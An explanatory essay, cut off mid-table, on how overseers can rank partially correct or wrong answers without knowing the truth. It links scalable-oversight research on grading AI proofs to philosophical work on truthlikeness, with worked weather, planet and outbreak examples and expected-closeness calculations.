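# Grading partially correct answers when overseers cannot verify the truth

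## The problem of marking answers nobody can check

Grading without an answer key means judging how good an answer is without knowing the correct one. Teachers and journal referees have always done some of this. It has become its own research subject because people now ask AI systems questions that people cannot answer themselves, and still need to judge which answers are better. Many of these answers are partly correct, either because they get some things right and others wrong or because they are false but close to the truth.

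One example from number theory is the Erdős–Straus conjecture that for every whole number n greater than 2, the fraction 4/n is the sum of three different unit fractions. For instance, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* includes the conjecture among 68 associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had proved or disproved as of August 2026. Suppose an AI system submits three attempted proofs of it, and all three fail.

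Proof A works by cases, with correct formulas for every even n and for every n that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. (If n = 4k − 1, then 4/n = 1/k + 1/(kn), and the last fraction splits into two different ones.) These cases cover three quarters of all numbers. For the remaining quarter, Proof A contains only the claim that a similar formula exists. Proof B treats all n at once, and its reasoning is sound except for one lemma (an intermediate claim), for which it has only a sketch of a proof. Proof C is a list of correct solutions for the first million values of n, followed by the conclusion that the pattern continues forever.

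An examiner who has no solution must now rank them. C probably comes last, even though nearly every line of it is true. A and B are harder to place. If B's lemma is true, B is one step short of a complete proof, and A seems minor by comparison. If the lemma is false, B establishes nothing about any n, while A's three quarters still stand. The examiner cannot resolve this by proving the lemma, because that would mean proving the conjecture.

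### Supervising a system that knows more

The wider problem is called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it as the problem of enabling a weaker system to supervise a stronger one reliably. The supervisor, or overseer, may be a person or another AI system, and is called a grader when giving a score or a ranking.

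*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) attributes an older definition of scalable oversight to Amodei and colleagues in 2016, who were concerned with how to make a limited amount of human oversight go far enough in training. This is a somewhat different problem, since a reviewer with a thousand pieces of code to approve could check any one of them in a week but does not have a thousand weeks, whereas the examiner of the three proofs could spend a year and still not know. In practice the two problems overlap, because a check that takes more work than the whole project is practically impossible. The 2026 paper also notes that there is no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, so most of what is known about them comes from experiments.

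Grades have two uses here. As evaluation scores, they tell people how capable a system is. As rewards, they are numbers given to a model's answers during training, and the model is trained to increase them. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives both uses as reasons for wanting a better grader of proofs. A wrong grade misleads whoever reads it when it is used as an evaluation score, and it changes the model when it is used as a reward.

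For either use, a right-or-wrong mark gives very little information when every answer is wrong. *FrontierMath Erdős* is a clear example because its marking is so strict. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody needs to argue about the verdict. Of the five models that tried, only an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had any success, settling two conjectures. The other four scored zero, whatever partial progress they made, and Proof A would have scored the same as an empty file. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their set-up gives no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, though mathematicians would often regard such a result as the last word on the conjecture.

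A binary mark gives a long proof with one error the same grade as a worthless proof, though human referees distinguish between them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) collected 16 AI-written proofs of research problems and the referees' reports on them, excluding one system whose proofs each had many errors. Three of the 16 proofs were correct. The other 13 contained 24 errors in total, an average of fewer than two each.

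Ma and colleagues estimated how much is lost when a grader can only label proofs correct or incorrect. They had OpenAI's o3 model write 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems and asked several automatic graders to pick the best proof for each problem. Human experts had marked the proofs from 0 to 7. The proofs picked by a correct-or-incorrect grader, which had no basis for choosing among proofs with the same label, averaged 2.48. Those picked by the researchers' own grader, which scored from 0 to 7, averaged 4.14, and always picking the best proof would have given 4.62. Some of the gain may not come from the finer scale, because the researchers' grader also pooled five runs and had a reference solution and a marking scheme.

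### Hidden keys, checkable answers and the hard case

"No answer key" can mean several things, and they differ greatly in how much trouble they cause.

Sometimes an answer key exists but the grader does not have it. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten research questions whose answers they knew and kept encrypted for a short time. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) turned this into a formal benchmark with graded solutions. Researchers who study graders also withhold the key on purpose. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) compare a full setting, where a model grades with a reference solution and marking scheme, with a blind setting, where it sees only the problem and the attempted proof.

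Bowman and colleagues proposed an experimental design, called sandwiching, that relies on an answer key hidden from the participants. The researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants must get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and experts judge the results only at the end. In a first trial, the researchers used existing test answers instead of experts. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, participants who could chat with an unreliable model beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. Hidden-key experiments are attractive because researchers can afterwards check the grader's judgments against the key.

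In other cases nobody knows the answer, but a proposed answer is easy to check. The Open Problems collection in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* consists of unsolved mathematical problems chosen so that an ordinary computer program can check a proposed solution. One is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular symmetry group. Mathematicians have looked for one without success, but testing a candidate is quick. Lean can similarly check proofs of general statements, provided that someone can write the statement and the proof in Lean. These checks let an overseer easily accept correct solutions from a far more capable system, but when two polynomials both fail, the program gives no useful information about which is the better attempt.

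The remaining questions have no answer key, and nobody would recognise a right answer as right. The examiner of the three proofs is close to this position, as are most people who ask for a forecast, a diagnosis of a rare condition or a new theory. The problem is common even in mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom observe that the vast majority of open problems require a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a program can test. Prose proofs have to be read, which Epoch AI describes as labour-intensive and error-prone even for humans. *ProofCouncil* (2026), about an AI agent for open mathematical problems, reports that three outside experts judged one of the agent's arguments "likely correct". They and the mathematician who had submitted the problem verified most of it only later.

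Whether an answer can be checked depends on who is grading it and when. A specialist may be able to check a proof that a student cannot, and an overseer who cannot check a proof in March may be able to by June.

Experiments provide the least evidence about grading answers that nobody can check. Benchmark makers understandably tend to avoid such cases. *Apodex Discovery* (2026), for example, rejected candidate questions if success on them depended on unstructured expert judgment. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer to the problem than most. They collected 500 unsolved questions from the Stack Exchange websites, on subjects from mathematics to mythology, and built automatic validators to screen models' answers. The validators are meant to rule out false answers and pass the rest to human reviewers, because proving an answer right would be too difficult. But to test the validators,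 Nie and colleagues had to use a different set of hard questions with known answers. They then checked that the results carried over to 30 questions from their own sources, which also had known answers. This is sensible, but an experiment that relies on known answers can't measure a grader's accuracy on questions whose answers nobody can check.

### Accepting, scoring and ordering

A grader may have to accept or reject an answer, give it an absolute score such as 4 out of 7, or decide which of two wrong answers is better. A grader can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another, though people often speak of "evaluation" as if it were a single skill.

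Giving an absolute score requires a standard as well as the ability to spot mistakes. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets out two marking policies for proofs. Under its olympiad policy, a missing argument is a substantial fault if it is nontrivial and the result depends on it. Under its policy for expert-level mathematics, the same gap is minor as long as the solution states the claim, gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has found a definite reason why the route fails. Proof B would fail under the olympiad policy but might well pass under the expert-level policy.

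The First Proof project has met the same difficulty. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), referees scored correctness in the project's third batch, released on 14 October 2026, on a scale from −1 to 1. A declined problem scored zero, so a bad enough proof could do worse than no proof. The pass mark was an average of 0.5, which allowed for small, easily corrected errors. The five systems passed 9, 7, 4, 3 and 0 of the ten problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling these figures with the second batch's, because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

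Human graders also find it hard to agree on partial credit, even with a marking scheme. Ospanov and colleagues cite agreement of about 90% between judges in mathematics competitions that mark proofs simply right or wrong. When two of their own annotators marked 48 flawed olympiad solutions from 0 to 7, they gave exactly the same mark 58% of the time and came within a point of each other 85% of the time. The two settings are not strictly comparable, and exact agreement is bound to fall as the number of possible marks rises. But partial credit is also harder to judge, because one mistake early in a proof can invalidate much of what follows, and two graders who find the same mistake may still disagree about how many marks to deduct.

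A grader who orders two wrong answers does not have to say how bad either one is, as a grader who scores them does. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as a function that takes a question and two wrong answers and returns 1 if the first is less wrong, −1 if the second is, and 0 if the two are inseparable. In one of its examples, the shortest path through a network has length 5, so a path of length 8 is less wrong than a path of length 11. The language models in the study, all from 2024 or earlier, ordered pairs of wrong answers correctly up to 70.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

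A grader that can tell correct answers from wrong ones can't necessarily rank the wrong ones, partly for logical reasons. A perfect checker rejects A, B and C alike because all three are wrong, so its verdicts don't show which is better. Conversely, a grader that always picked the better of two answers might be unable to tell whether that answer was correct.

The same split appears in practice. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro mark olympiad proofs from 0 to 7 in one pass, without a reference solution. The model separated correct from incorrect proofs well but was worse at giving partial credit, mostly because it was too generous to weak and half-finished work. On one collection of proofs, its mark was within a point of the human mark only 32% of the time, while always giving the most common mark would have achieved 56%. On a second collection,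 it beat that baseline by 50% to 31%. Its marks correlated with the human ones (the rank correlations were about 0.6), but much of that correlation may come from separating correct proofs from incorrect ones, so it does not show how well the model ranks incorrect proofs.

Mahdavi and colleagues suggest a reason that bears directly on Proof B. A grader can reject a proof by finding one error, but judging how far an unfinished proof has got requires some idea of where its approach leads. A grader who cannot complete the proof along those lines may not have that idea, even if they know a different solution.

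### Two questions in one

Whether an overseer can tell which of two wrong answers is closer to the truth depends on two questions that are best considered separately.

One question is whether closeness to the truth is well defined. Even if the examiner received a full proof of the Erdős–Straus conjecture next year, by a method unrelated to A or B, and B's lemma turned out to be true, the ranking might still be open to dispute. B's missing lemma could be as hard to prove as the conjecture itself, and the three quarters of the numbers that A covers are the easy ones. Two examiners who knew everything about the problem could disagree because they count different things as progress, so the overseer's ignorance may be only part of the difficulty.

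The other question is whether an overseer who does not know the truth can estimate closeness once someone has defined it. For paths through a network, this is easy. If both answers are real paths, the one of length 8 must be closer than the one of length 11, because no path is shorter than the shortest. The grader does not need to know that the shortest has length 5. Proofs cannot be compared so easily. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that when automatic graders of exam answers lose their rubric, the list of criteria with points attached, "grading turns back into answering". If that held for every task, an overseer who could not answer a question could not grade attempts at it either, and the examiner could only guess how to grade A and B.

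## What makes one wrong answer closer to the truth than another

The solar system has eight planets, so the answers "nine" and "nine billion" are both wrong, but "nine" is much closer to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) uses this example to introduce the problem of truthlikeness, or closeness to the truth, which philosophers have worked on since the early 1960s. *Approaching probabilistic laws* (Niiniluoto, 2021) separates the logical problem of what closeness means from the epistemic problem of estimating it without knowing the truth.

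How close an answer is to the truth doesn't depend only on whether it is true or only on how much information it gives. "The number of planets is not nine" is true but leaves almost everything open, and the false answer "nine" is arguably closer to the whole truth. Cevolani (2011), in *Verisimilitude and strongly semantic information*, points out that if only truth counted, an empty truth such as "it will rain or it won't" would be as good as any answer, while a contradiction would be the best answer if only information counted, because it rules out every possibility. *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements* (2026) makes the related complaint that calling a whole scientific model false hides the differences between the precise predictions, deliberate simplifications such as frictionless surfaces, and plain mistakes that models often combine.

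Closeness also differs from probability. Vignero and Wenmackers (2021), in *Degrees of riskiness, falsifiability, and truthlikeness*, adapt an example in which two stock market forecasters each predict a range for next year's index. Both ranges are centred on the same value, but one is ten times narrower. The index ends up just outside the narrow range and inside the wide one. The narrow forecast now has a probability of zero, but it was much bolder and only just missed. Someone looking for a good forecaster might reasonably want to know how the person who made it did so well.

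### Popper's definition and why it fails

Karl Popper needed a definition of closeness to the truth because he thought science could make progress through a series of false theories. In 1963 he proposed one based on a theory's consequences, meaning everything that follows logically from it. Theory X is closer to the truth than theory Y if X has all of Y's true consequences, has no false consequences that Y lacks, and does better than Y on at least one of these counts. *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness* (2018) writes the first two conditions as Cn_T(X) ⊇ Cn_T(Y) and Cn_F(X) ⊆ Cn_F(Y), where Cn_T and Cn_F are the sets of true and false consequences.

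Popper's definition cannot rank one false theory as closer to the truth than another. Pavel Tichý and David Miller proved this independently in 1974. According to the notes to Oddie (1986), in *Popper on Truthlikeness*, Carl Hempel had proved a slightly more restricted version in 1970 but did not publish it. Oddie and Cevolani (2022), in *Why Popper’s definition of truthlikeness fails*, set out the proof, which needs only elementary logic.

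Let X and Y both be false, and let f be a false consequence of X. Such an f exists because X is false and follows from itself.

Suppose X has a true consequence, a, that Y lacks. Then "a and f" also follows from X, and it is false because f is false. But "a and f" does not follow from Y, because then a would follow from Y too. So X has a false consequence that Y lacks, which the definition forbids.

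Now suppose Y has a false consequence, g, that X lacks. The statement "either f is false or g is true" follows from Y because g does, and it is true because f is false. But it does not follow from X. If it did, X would also imply g, because X implies f. So Y has a true consequence that X lacks, which the definition also forbids.

An example that Tichý used makes this easier to see. The weather is either hot or cold, either rainy or dry, and either windy or still. In fact it is hot, rainy and windy. Here are three wrong answers:

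- Answer A: cold, rainy and windy.
- Answer B: cold, dry and windy.
- Answer C: cold, dry and still.

Answer A seems closer to the truth than B, because A is right about the rain and the two agree on everything else. But A implies a falsehood that B does not, "cold and rainy", and B implies a truth that A does not, "hot or dry", so neither is closer on Popper's definition.

Counting consequences instead of comparing the sets does not help. With three conditions, each of these answers has 128 logically distinct consequences, 64 true and 64 false.

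Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025) describes Popper's reaction as disappointing, because he replied only that a precise definition wasn't necessary. He was also tempted to ignore false consequences and compare only the true ones. But then adding any further claim to a false theory would bring it closer to the truth. "There are nine planets, and they are all made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets", because it keeps every true consequence of the shorter claim and adds another, "either there are not nine planets or they are all made of green cheese".

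Popper's definition treats all consequences alike. B implies "hot or dry" only because B is wrong about the rain, so giving B credit for it seems perverse. Some philosophers therefore count only consequences that meet some definition of relevance. Others, including Tichý, start from how similar the possible states of the world are to each other.

### Counting errors, and what to do about vague answers

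Three conditions give eight possible kinds of weather. Tichý suggested measuring the distance between two of them by counting the conditions on which they differ. Answer A is then at distance 1 from the truth, B at distance 2 and C at distance 3, which is the order most people would expect.

A, B and C each describe exactly one of the eight possibilities, but many answers allow several. "It will be cold" allows four, at distances 1, 2, 2 and 3 from the truth, and a measure has to combine these distances into one number.

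Tichý and Graham Oddie take the average, which for "cold" is 2. Niiniluoto combines the smallest distance with the sum of all the distances. *Engineering Semantic Communication* (2022) gives his formula as γ × minimum + λ × sum, where γ and λ are weights the user chooses. The minimum measures how close the answer is to being true, and is zero if it is true. The sum grows with every inaccurate possibility the answer leaves open, so it penalises vagueness.

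The table compares the two measures. In the min-sum column, both parts run from 0 to 1 and have equal weight. Lower values are closer to the truth. The two columns use different scales, so only the order within each column matters.

| Answer | Distances of the possibilities it allows | Average | Min-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot and rainy (true) | 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Hot (true) | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
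| A: cold, rainy and windy | 1 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Cold or still | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1.83 | 0.63 |
| Cold | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| B: cold, dry and windy | 2 | 2.00 | 0.42 |
| Cold and dry | 2, 3 | 2.50 | 0.54 |
| C: cold, dry and still | 3 | 3.00 | 0.63 |

(The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints averages of 1.3 for "hot" and 1.7 for "cold", but its own distances give 1 and 2.)

Both measures rank A above B and B above C. They always give the same ranking for complete answers like these, because when an answer allows only one possibility, its minimum, sum and average distances from the truth are equal. They can rank vague answers differently, because those allow more than one possibility.

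The answers "cold" and "cold or still" are both false, but the average and min-sum measures disagree about which is closer to the truth. On the average measure, "cold or still" is closer. On the min-sum measure, "cold" is closer, whatever positive weight the sum has, because the two answers have the same minimum and "cold" has the smaller sum. Each ranking has a sensible argument for it. *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness* argues that both answers give only false information and that "cold or still" gives less of it. It also reports Niiniluoto's reply that "cold or still" is less informative and doesn't improve on the best guess, since each answer allows a possibility with only one error.

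The min-sum and average measures also disagree about true answers. On the min-sum measure, making a true answer more specific always brings it closer to the truth, as long as it stays true. This seems a natural principle, but the average measure violates it. "Hot or dry" has an average distance of 1.5 from the truth, while the less specific "hot or dry or windy" has an average distance of 1.43 and so counts as closer.

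However, the planets example suggests that the principle may be wrong. "From 10 to 20" seems closer to the truth than "19 or 20", even though it is less specific. It would be odd if adding the correct number, 8, to both answers reversed their order, so "8, or from 10 to 20" should be closer than "8, 19 or 20". Yet both of these answers are true, and the second is more specific. It is more specific only because it leaves out 10 to 18, which are better wrong guesses than 19 and 20. The average measure gives the same order, with 6.4 for the vaguer answer and 7.7 for the more specific one.

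Even a change of scale can change which answer is closer to the truth. The encyclopedia's illustration of min-sum uses the raw sum of the distances, which gives C a score of 3 and "cold" a score of 4.5, so C is closer even though it is wrong about everything. With both parts on a scale from 0 to 1, as in the table, "cold" is closer. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner, whom the encyclopedia quotes, argue that there is apparently no objective way to choose between such measures.

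For graders, the question is how to treat hedging. If one system gives a detailed wrong answer and another gives a vague wrong answer, two graders with the same answer key can rank them differently without either making a mistake.

### Miller's objection

David Miller raised a more serious problem, which also affects complete answers. His example uses two new weather conditions. Weather is "minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Anyone who knows whether it is hot, minnesotan and arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, so the new description gives the same information as the old one, but the number of errors in a wrong answer can depend on which description is used.

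| | In the usual terms | Errors | In the new terms | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | hot, rainy, windy | 0 | hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 0 |
| A | cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| B | cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| C | cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

The order has reversed, although the weather and the answers are the same. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer either set of terms. "Minnesotan" may seem artificial because we define it using "hot" and "rainy", but someone who grew up with the new terms could say the same about "rainy", which they would define as weather that is both hot and minnesotan, or neither.

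One serious reply is that some descriptions are privileged because they correspond to real divisions in nature. Hot, rainy and windy might be genuine properties, perhaps because they take part in causes and effects, while minnesotan is just a definition. This is plausible for the weather, but then nobody can estimate closeness without some idea of which properties are genuine. Suppose a grader knows only that it is raining. In the usual terms, A must be closer than B, since they differ only about the rain. In the new terms, A need not be closer, and B is closer if the weather is in fact hot, rainy and windy. The encyclopedia suggests that evidence about, for instance, which properties have causal roles might help here too, by letting a grader assign probabilities to the candidates.

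The reply works less well when both descriptions are perfectly natural. Suppose the temperatures on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday are 20, 25 and 23 degrees. One forecaster predicts 18, 23 and 21, and another predicts 18, 25 and 23. If the grader counts wrong temperatures, the forecaster who was two degrees too low every day has three errors and the other has one. If the grader instead counts Monday's temperature and the changes since Monday, the forecaster who was always two degrees too low has one error and the other has three. The reversal is the same as in Miller's example, but it involves no strange terms. A farmer worried about frost has good reason to care about the temperatures, and a scientist studying warming has good reason to care about the changes. (A grader could measure the errors in degrees instead of counting them, but would still have to choose between temperatures and changes.)

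Tichý himself replied in 1978 that the two languages do not express the same propositions. If the eight kinds of weather are the corners of a cube, with neighbouring corners differing in one condition, then A is next to the truth in the usual terms but at the opposite corner in the new ones. He held that a possibility is partly defined by its neighbours, so two corners with different neighbours cannot be the same possibility. "Hot, rainy and windy" and "hot, minnesotan and arizonan" would then be answers to different questions, and the two rankings would not contradict each other.

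This avoids the contradiction but has a serious drawback. Two groups of forecasters could use the two languages, observe the same weather and make what looks like the same forecast, yet one group could be close to the truth and the other far from it, with no common standard for comparing them. The encyclopedia concludes that anyone who wants to avoid this result must accept that some ways of describing the world really are better than others.

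Neither reply gives a ranking that holds under every description. But the choice of description need not be arbitrary, because the question often determines which one to use. Niiniluoto's account allows for this by letting the target of an inquiry be chosen to suit the problem. If someone asks whether to pack a coat and an umbrella, for example, a grader has no reason to count minnesotan errors.

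### A rubric is also a description

The same issue arises in everyday grading, because whoever writes a rubric decides which facts count as separate items and how much each is worth. *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness* shows that rubric scoring is close to the philosophers' measures. It starts with a rubric-like score, the share of basic items an answer gets right minus the share it gets wrong. It then extends this score to vague answers and proves that the extended score always ranks answers the same way as the average measure.

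Suppose that people in a town fall ill and investigators later confirm the cause. The bacterium *Campylobacter*, from cattle manure, entered the water supply through a cracked main under Mill Road after heavy rain. Before this was known, two AI systems had offered explanations:

- Answer P: *Campylobacter* from cattle manure got into the reservoir during a dry spell.
- Answer Q: a factory solvent seeped into a cracked main under Mill Road after heavy rain.

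A doctor and an engineer now mark both answers with the same key in front of them.

| Item | Correct in | Doctor's points | Engineer's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contaminant was a bacterium | P | 2 | 1 |
| It came from cattle manure | P | 2 | 1 |
| It entered through a cracked main | Q | 1 | 2 |
| Heavy rain washed it in | Q | 1 | 2 |
| **Total for P** | | **4** | **2** |
| **Total for Q** | | **2** | **4** |

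The doctor ranks P first and the engineer ranks Q first. Neither has made a factual mistake, and a better answer key would not resolve their disagreement.

The choice of items can have the same effect even if every item is worth one point. With the four items above, P and Q would tie at two points each. Adding an item for identifying the bacterium as *Campylobacter* would put P ahead by three points to two, while instead adding one for the location of the crack would put Q ahead by the same margin. Both items are true and reasonable to ask for.

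The ranking also depends on how heavily errors are penalized. *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness* mentions a version of its score that multiplies the share of wrong items by an adjustable weight. Answer R is more cautious than P and says only that the contaminant was a bacterium. On the four items, P has two right and two wrong, while R has one right and none wrong. If errors carry no penalty, P scores 2 and R scores 1. If each error cancels one correct item, P scores 0 and R still scores 1. The two answers tie when the penalty for an error is half the credit for a correct item, and R scores higher when the penalty is larger than that.

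Some rankings are harder to reverse than this one. In the usual weather terms, answer A is right about everything B is right about, and it is also right about rain, which B gets wrong. A therefore ranks above B whatever positive weights a grader gives to heat, rain and wind. A grader could reverse the order only by changing the items themselves, as Miller did. The ranking of P and Q is easier to reverse because each is right where the other is wrong, so changing the weights can change which one ranks higher.

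The ranking of the two failed proofs of the Erdős–Straus conjecture also depends on the rubric. A rubric that awards one mark for each quarter of the numbers covered gives Proof A three marks out of four and Proof B none, because B's lemma is unproved. A rubric that awards marks for the steps of a general argument could put B well ahead.

How rubrics affect graders' accuracy is a separate question, which experiments can measure. But when an experiment checks a grader's rankings against experts' marks, the result depends on which items the experts chose and how they weighted them. A grader who disagrees with the experts about partial credit may have missed something or may have weighed the same facts differently.

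### Closeness and usefulness

The doctor and the engineer may not disagree about which answer is closer to the truth. The doctor needs to know what to treat and the engineer needs to know what to repair, so each gave more points to the facts that were more useful for that job. Hempel drew a similar distinction in 1960, arguing that the value of accepting a hypothesis in pure research should reflect scientific aims, not the practical consequences of acting on it.

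A wrong answer that is closer to the truth can do more harm than one that is further from it. Suppose the correct dose of a drug is 10 milligrams and 15 milligrams is dangerous. An answer of 15 milligrams is far closer to the truth than an answer of 10 kilograms, but it's also far more likely to hurt someone. A busy nurse might act on it, whereas nobody would administer 10 kilograms. An answer of 2 milligrams is also further from the correct dose than 15 milligrams is, but it might do nothing worse than fail to work.

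A grade for closeness therefore can't also serve as a grade for safety. An overseer who grades answers by the harm they might do has to consider which errors are dangerous, whether anyone would notice them, and what people would do with the answer. Grading by usefulness also requires knowing who is asking. Proof C is the most useful to someone who only wants to split 4/n into three unit fractions for values of n below a million, although it does the least to prove the conjecture.

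## Does judging closeness require knowing the truth?

Even after a grader has decided what counts as an error, the number of errors in an answer depends on what is true. Someone who knows that it is hot, rainy and windy can see that "cold, rainy and windy" has one error. Someone who has not looked outside cannot count the errors at all. Some philosophers of science have concluded that closeness to the truth is therefore a useless idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links the argument to Laudan (1977), Cohen (1980) and Newton-Smith (1981), and presents it as a dilemma. Applied to grading, it goes like this:

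1. Either the grader can find out the truth or the grader can't.
2. A grader who can find out the truth does not need the idea of closeness.
3. A grader who can't find out the truth can't find out how close an answer is to it either.
4. So the idea of closeness is of no practical use to any grader.

Premise 2 is more plausible for science than for grading. A scientist who has found the true theory can accept it and forget the false ones, but a teacher with an answer key still has to decide how many marks each wrong answer deserves. So for graders, the argument depends on premise 3.

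A comparison of two travellers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* gives a simple reason to believe premise 3. One wants to get as far as possible from home, in Helsinki, and can measure progress by the distance from there. The other wants to reach San Francisco and has to measure the distance that remains. Someone looking for an unknown truth is like the second traveller if he didn't know where San Francisco was, and so couldn't measure that distance. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions, suggested that we should therefore judge science by how far it has come from earlier beliefs, rather than by how far it still has to go.

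A grader might try to estimate closeness from evidence, an approach that Laudan (1981) criticized in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*. He argued that even a good definition of approximate truth would not give anyone grounds for calling a particular theory approximately true. He also objected to Ilkka Niiniluoto's method of estimating closeness. Such estimates depend on the evidence and concepts that people happen to have, he wrote, so they need not be related to real closeness, to which we have no access.

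This strongest form of the argument implies that a grader who estimates closeness is only measuring how well an answer agrees with the grader's own beliefs. Answers that repeat the grader's mistakes would score better than answers that correct them. Laudan had in mind historical cases such as the ether, an invisible medium that many nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through. Augustin Fresnel's version of the ether theory predicted a bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow, and experiments confirmed it. James Clerk Maxwell remarked that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in science. A well-informed examiner of the time would probably have taken marks off an answer that denied the ether existed.

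### Learning part of the truth

One reply is that people can learn some truths without learning the whole truth. Someone who hears from a reliable source that tomorrow will be hot seems to have made progress, even though they still know nothing about the rain or wind. A grader could credit an answer for each part that turns out to be right.

However, adding a truth to a mistaken belief can take it further from the truth. In the encyclopedia's example, someone believes that the solar system has either 7 or 100 planets and then learns, correctly, that it has more than 7, which leaves only 100. The true number is 8, so the two answers in the original belief were off by 1 and 92, an average of 46.5, while the new belief is off by 92. The new belief is also worse on the min-sum measure.

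On the average measure, learning something true can take a person further from the truth even if all their beliefs are true. For example, someone who believes that the number of planets is "8, or from 10 to 20" and learns that it is not between 10 and 18 will then believe that it is "8, 19 or 20", which is further from the truth on this measure. The min-sum measure avoids this problem for people whose beliefs are all true, but people seldom know that theirs are.

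Correcting part of an answer can move the final result further from the truth. Suppose an estimate of a building's heating bill uses a floor area that is 20% too large and a cost per square metre that is 20% too low. The two mistakes nearly cancel, and the total is only 4% too low. Correcting the floor area alone makes the total 20% too low. A grader who confirms that the revised estimate has one more correct figure therefore can't conclude that its total is closer.

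### Averaging over the possible truths

A better reply is that people often make good estimates of quantities they cannot observe. Tossing a bent coin provides evidence about its probability of landing heads, though no number of tosses will show the exact value. Niiniluoto works through this case. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, and the coin lands heads s times in n tosses, the expected value of the unknown probability is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Seven heads in ten tosses give 8/12, or about 0.67. On the measure of distance he uses, a guess of 0.6 has a smaller expected distance from the truth than a guess of 0.9, so a grader can rank the two guesses without learning the true value.

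Niiniluoto proposed a general version of this method in 1977. For an answer A and evidence e, where each C is one possible complete truth, the formula is:

**Expected closeness of A given e = the sum, over every C, of closeness(A given C) × P(C given e)**

The grader lists the possible truths and works out how close A is to each one. The grader then multiplies each closeness by the probability of that possibility and adds up the products. None of these steps requires knowing which possibility is true.

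Suppose a grader has heard a forecast but has not looked outside. Their credences, or degrees of belief, are 0.5 that it is hot, 0.9 that it is rainy and 0.6 that it is windy, and they treat the three conditions as independent. The answers are again A ("cold, rainy and windy"), B ("cold, dry and windy") and C ("cold, dry and still"). The table counts errors, so a lower number means a closer answer.

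| Possible weather | Probability | Errors in A | Errors in B | Errors in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy | 0.27 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hot, rainy, still | 0.18 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Hot, dry, windy | 0.03 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Hot, dry, still | 0.02 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 0.27 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cold, rainy, still | 0.18 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 0.03 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cold, dry, still | 0.02 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
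| **Expected errors** | | **1.0** | **1.8** | **2.0** |

The grader can get the same totals more quickly by adding up the chances that each part of the answer is wrong. For A, these are 0.5 for "cold", 0.1 for "rainy" and 0.4 for "windy", which makes 1.0. The expected number of errors is always the sum of the separate chances of error, even if the conditions are not independent, so the grader does not need to know whether rain and wind tend to occur together.

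The ranking may still be wrong. A has fewer errors than B only if it is raining, and B has fewer than C only if it is windy, so the chance that the whole order is right is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. There is also a 0.02 chance that the weather is cold, dry and still, in which case C is completely correct and the grader has put it last. Even then, the ranking would have been reasonable given the forecast.

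### Only the differences matter

A and B both include "cold" and "windy", so they are either both right or both wrong about each. These items therefore cannot affect which answer has fewer errors. The answers differ only about rain, where one of them must be right. A's expected advantage is the chance of rain minus the chance of dry weather, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. This is the gap between 1.0 and 1.8 in the table.

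A therefore beats B whenever rain is more likely than not. The order is the same whether the grader's credence in rain is 0.51 or 0.99, and the grader needs no opinion about the temperature or the wind.

The same reasoning applies to any two answers, X and Y, if the grader marks them item by item:

**Expected advantage of X over Y = the sum, over the items on which they differ, of weight × (chance X is right − chance Y is right)**

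A grader who knows very little about a subject may still know which of two answers is more likely to be right on the one point where they differ, and this is a serious problem for premise 3.

Ranking is harder when each answer is more likely to be right on different points. Consider again the illness in the town, before anyone has confirmed the cause. Answer P blames bacteria from cattle manure that got into the reservoir during a dry spell. Answer Q blames a factory solvent that seeped into a cracked main after heavy rain. Suppose the doctor and the engineer agree on these probabilities:

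| Question | Chance P is right | Chance Q is right |
|---|---|---|
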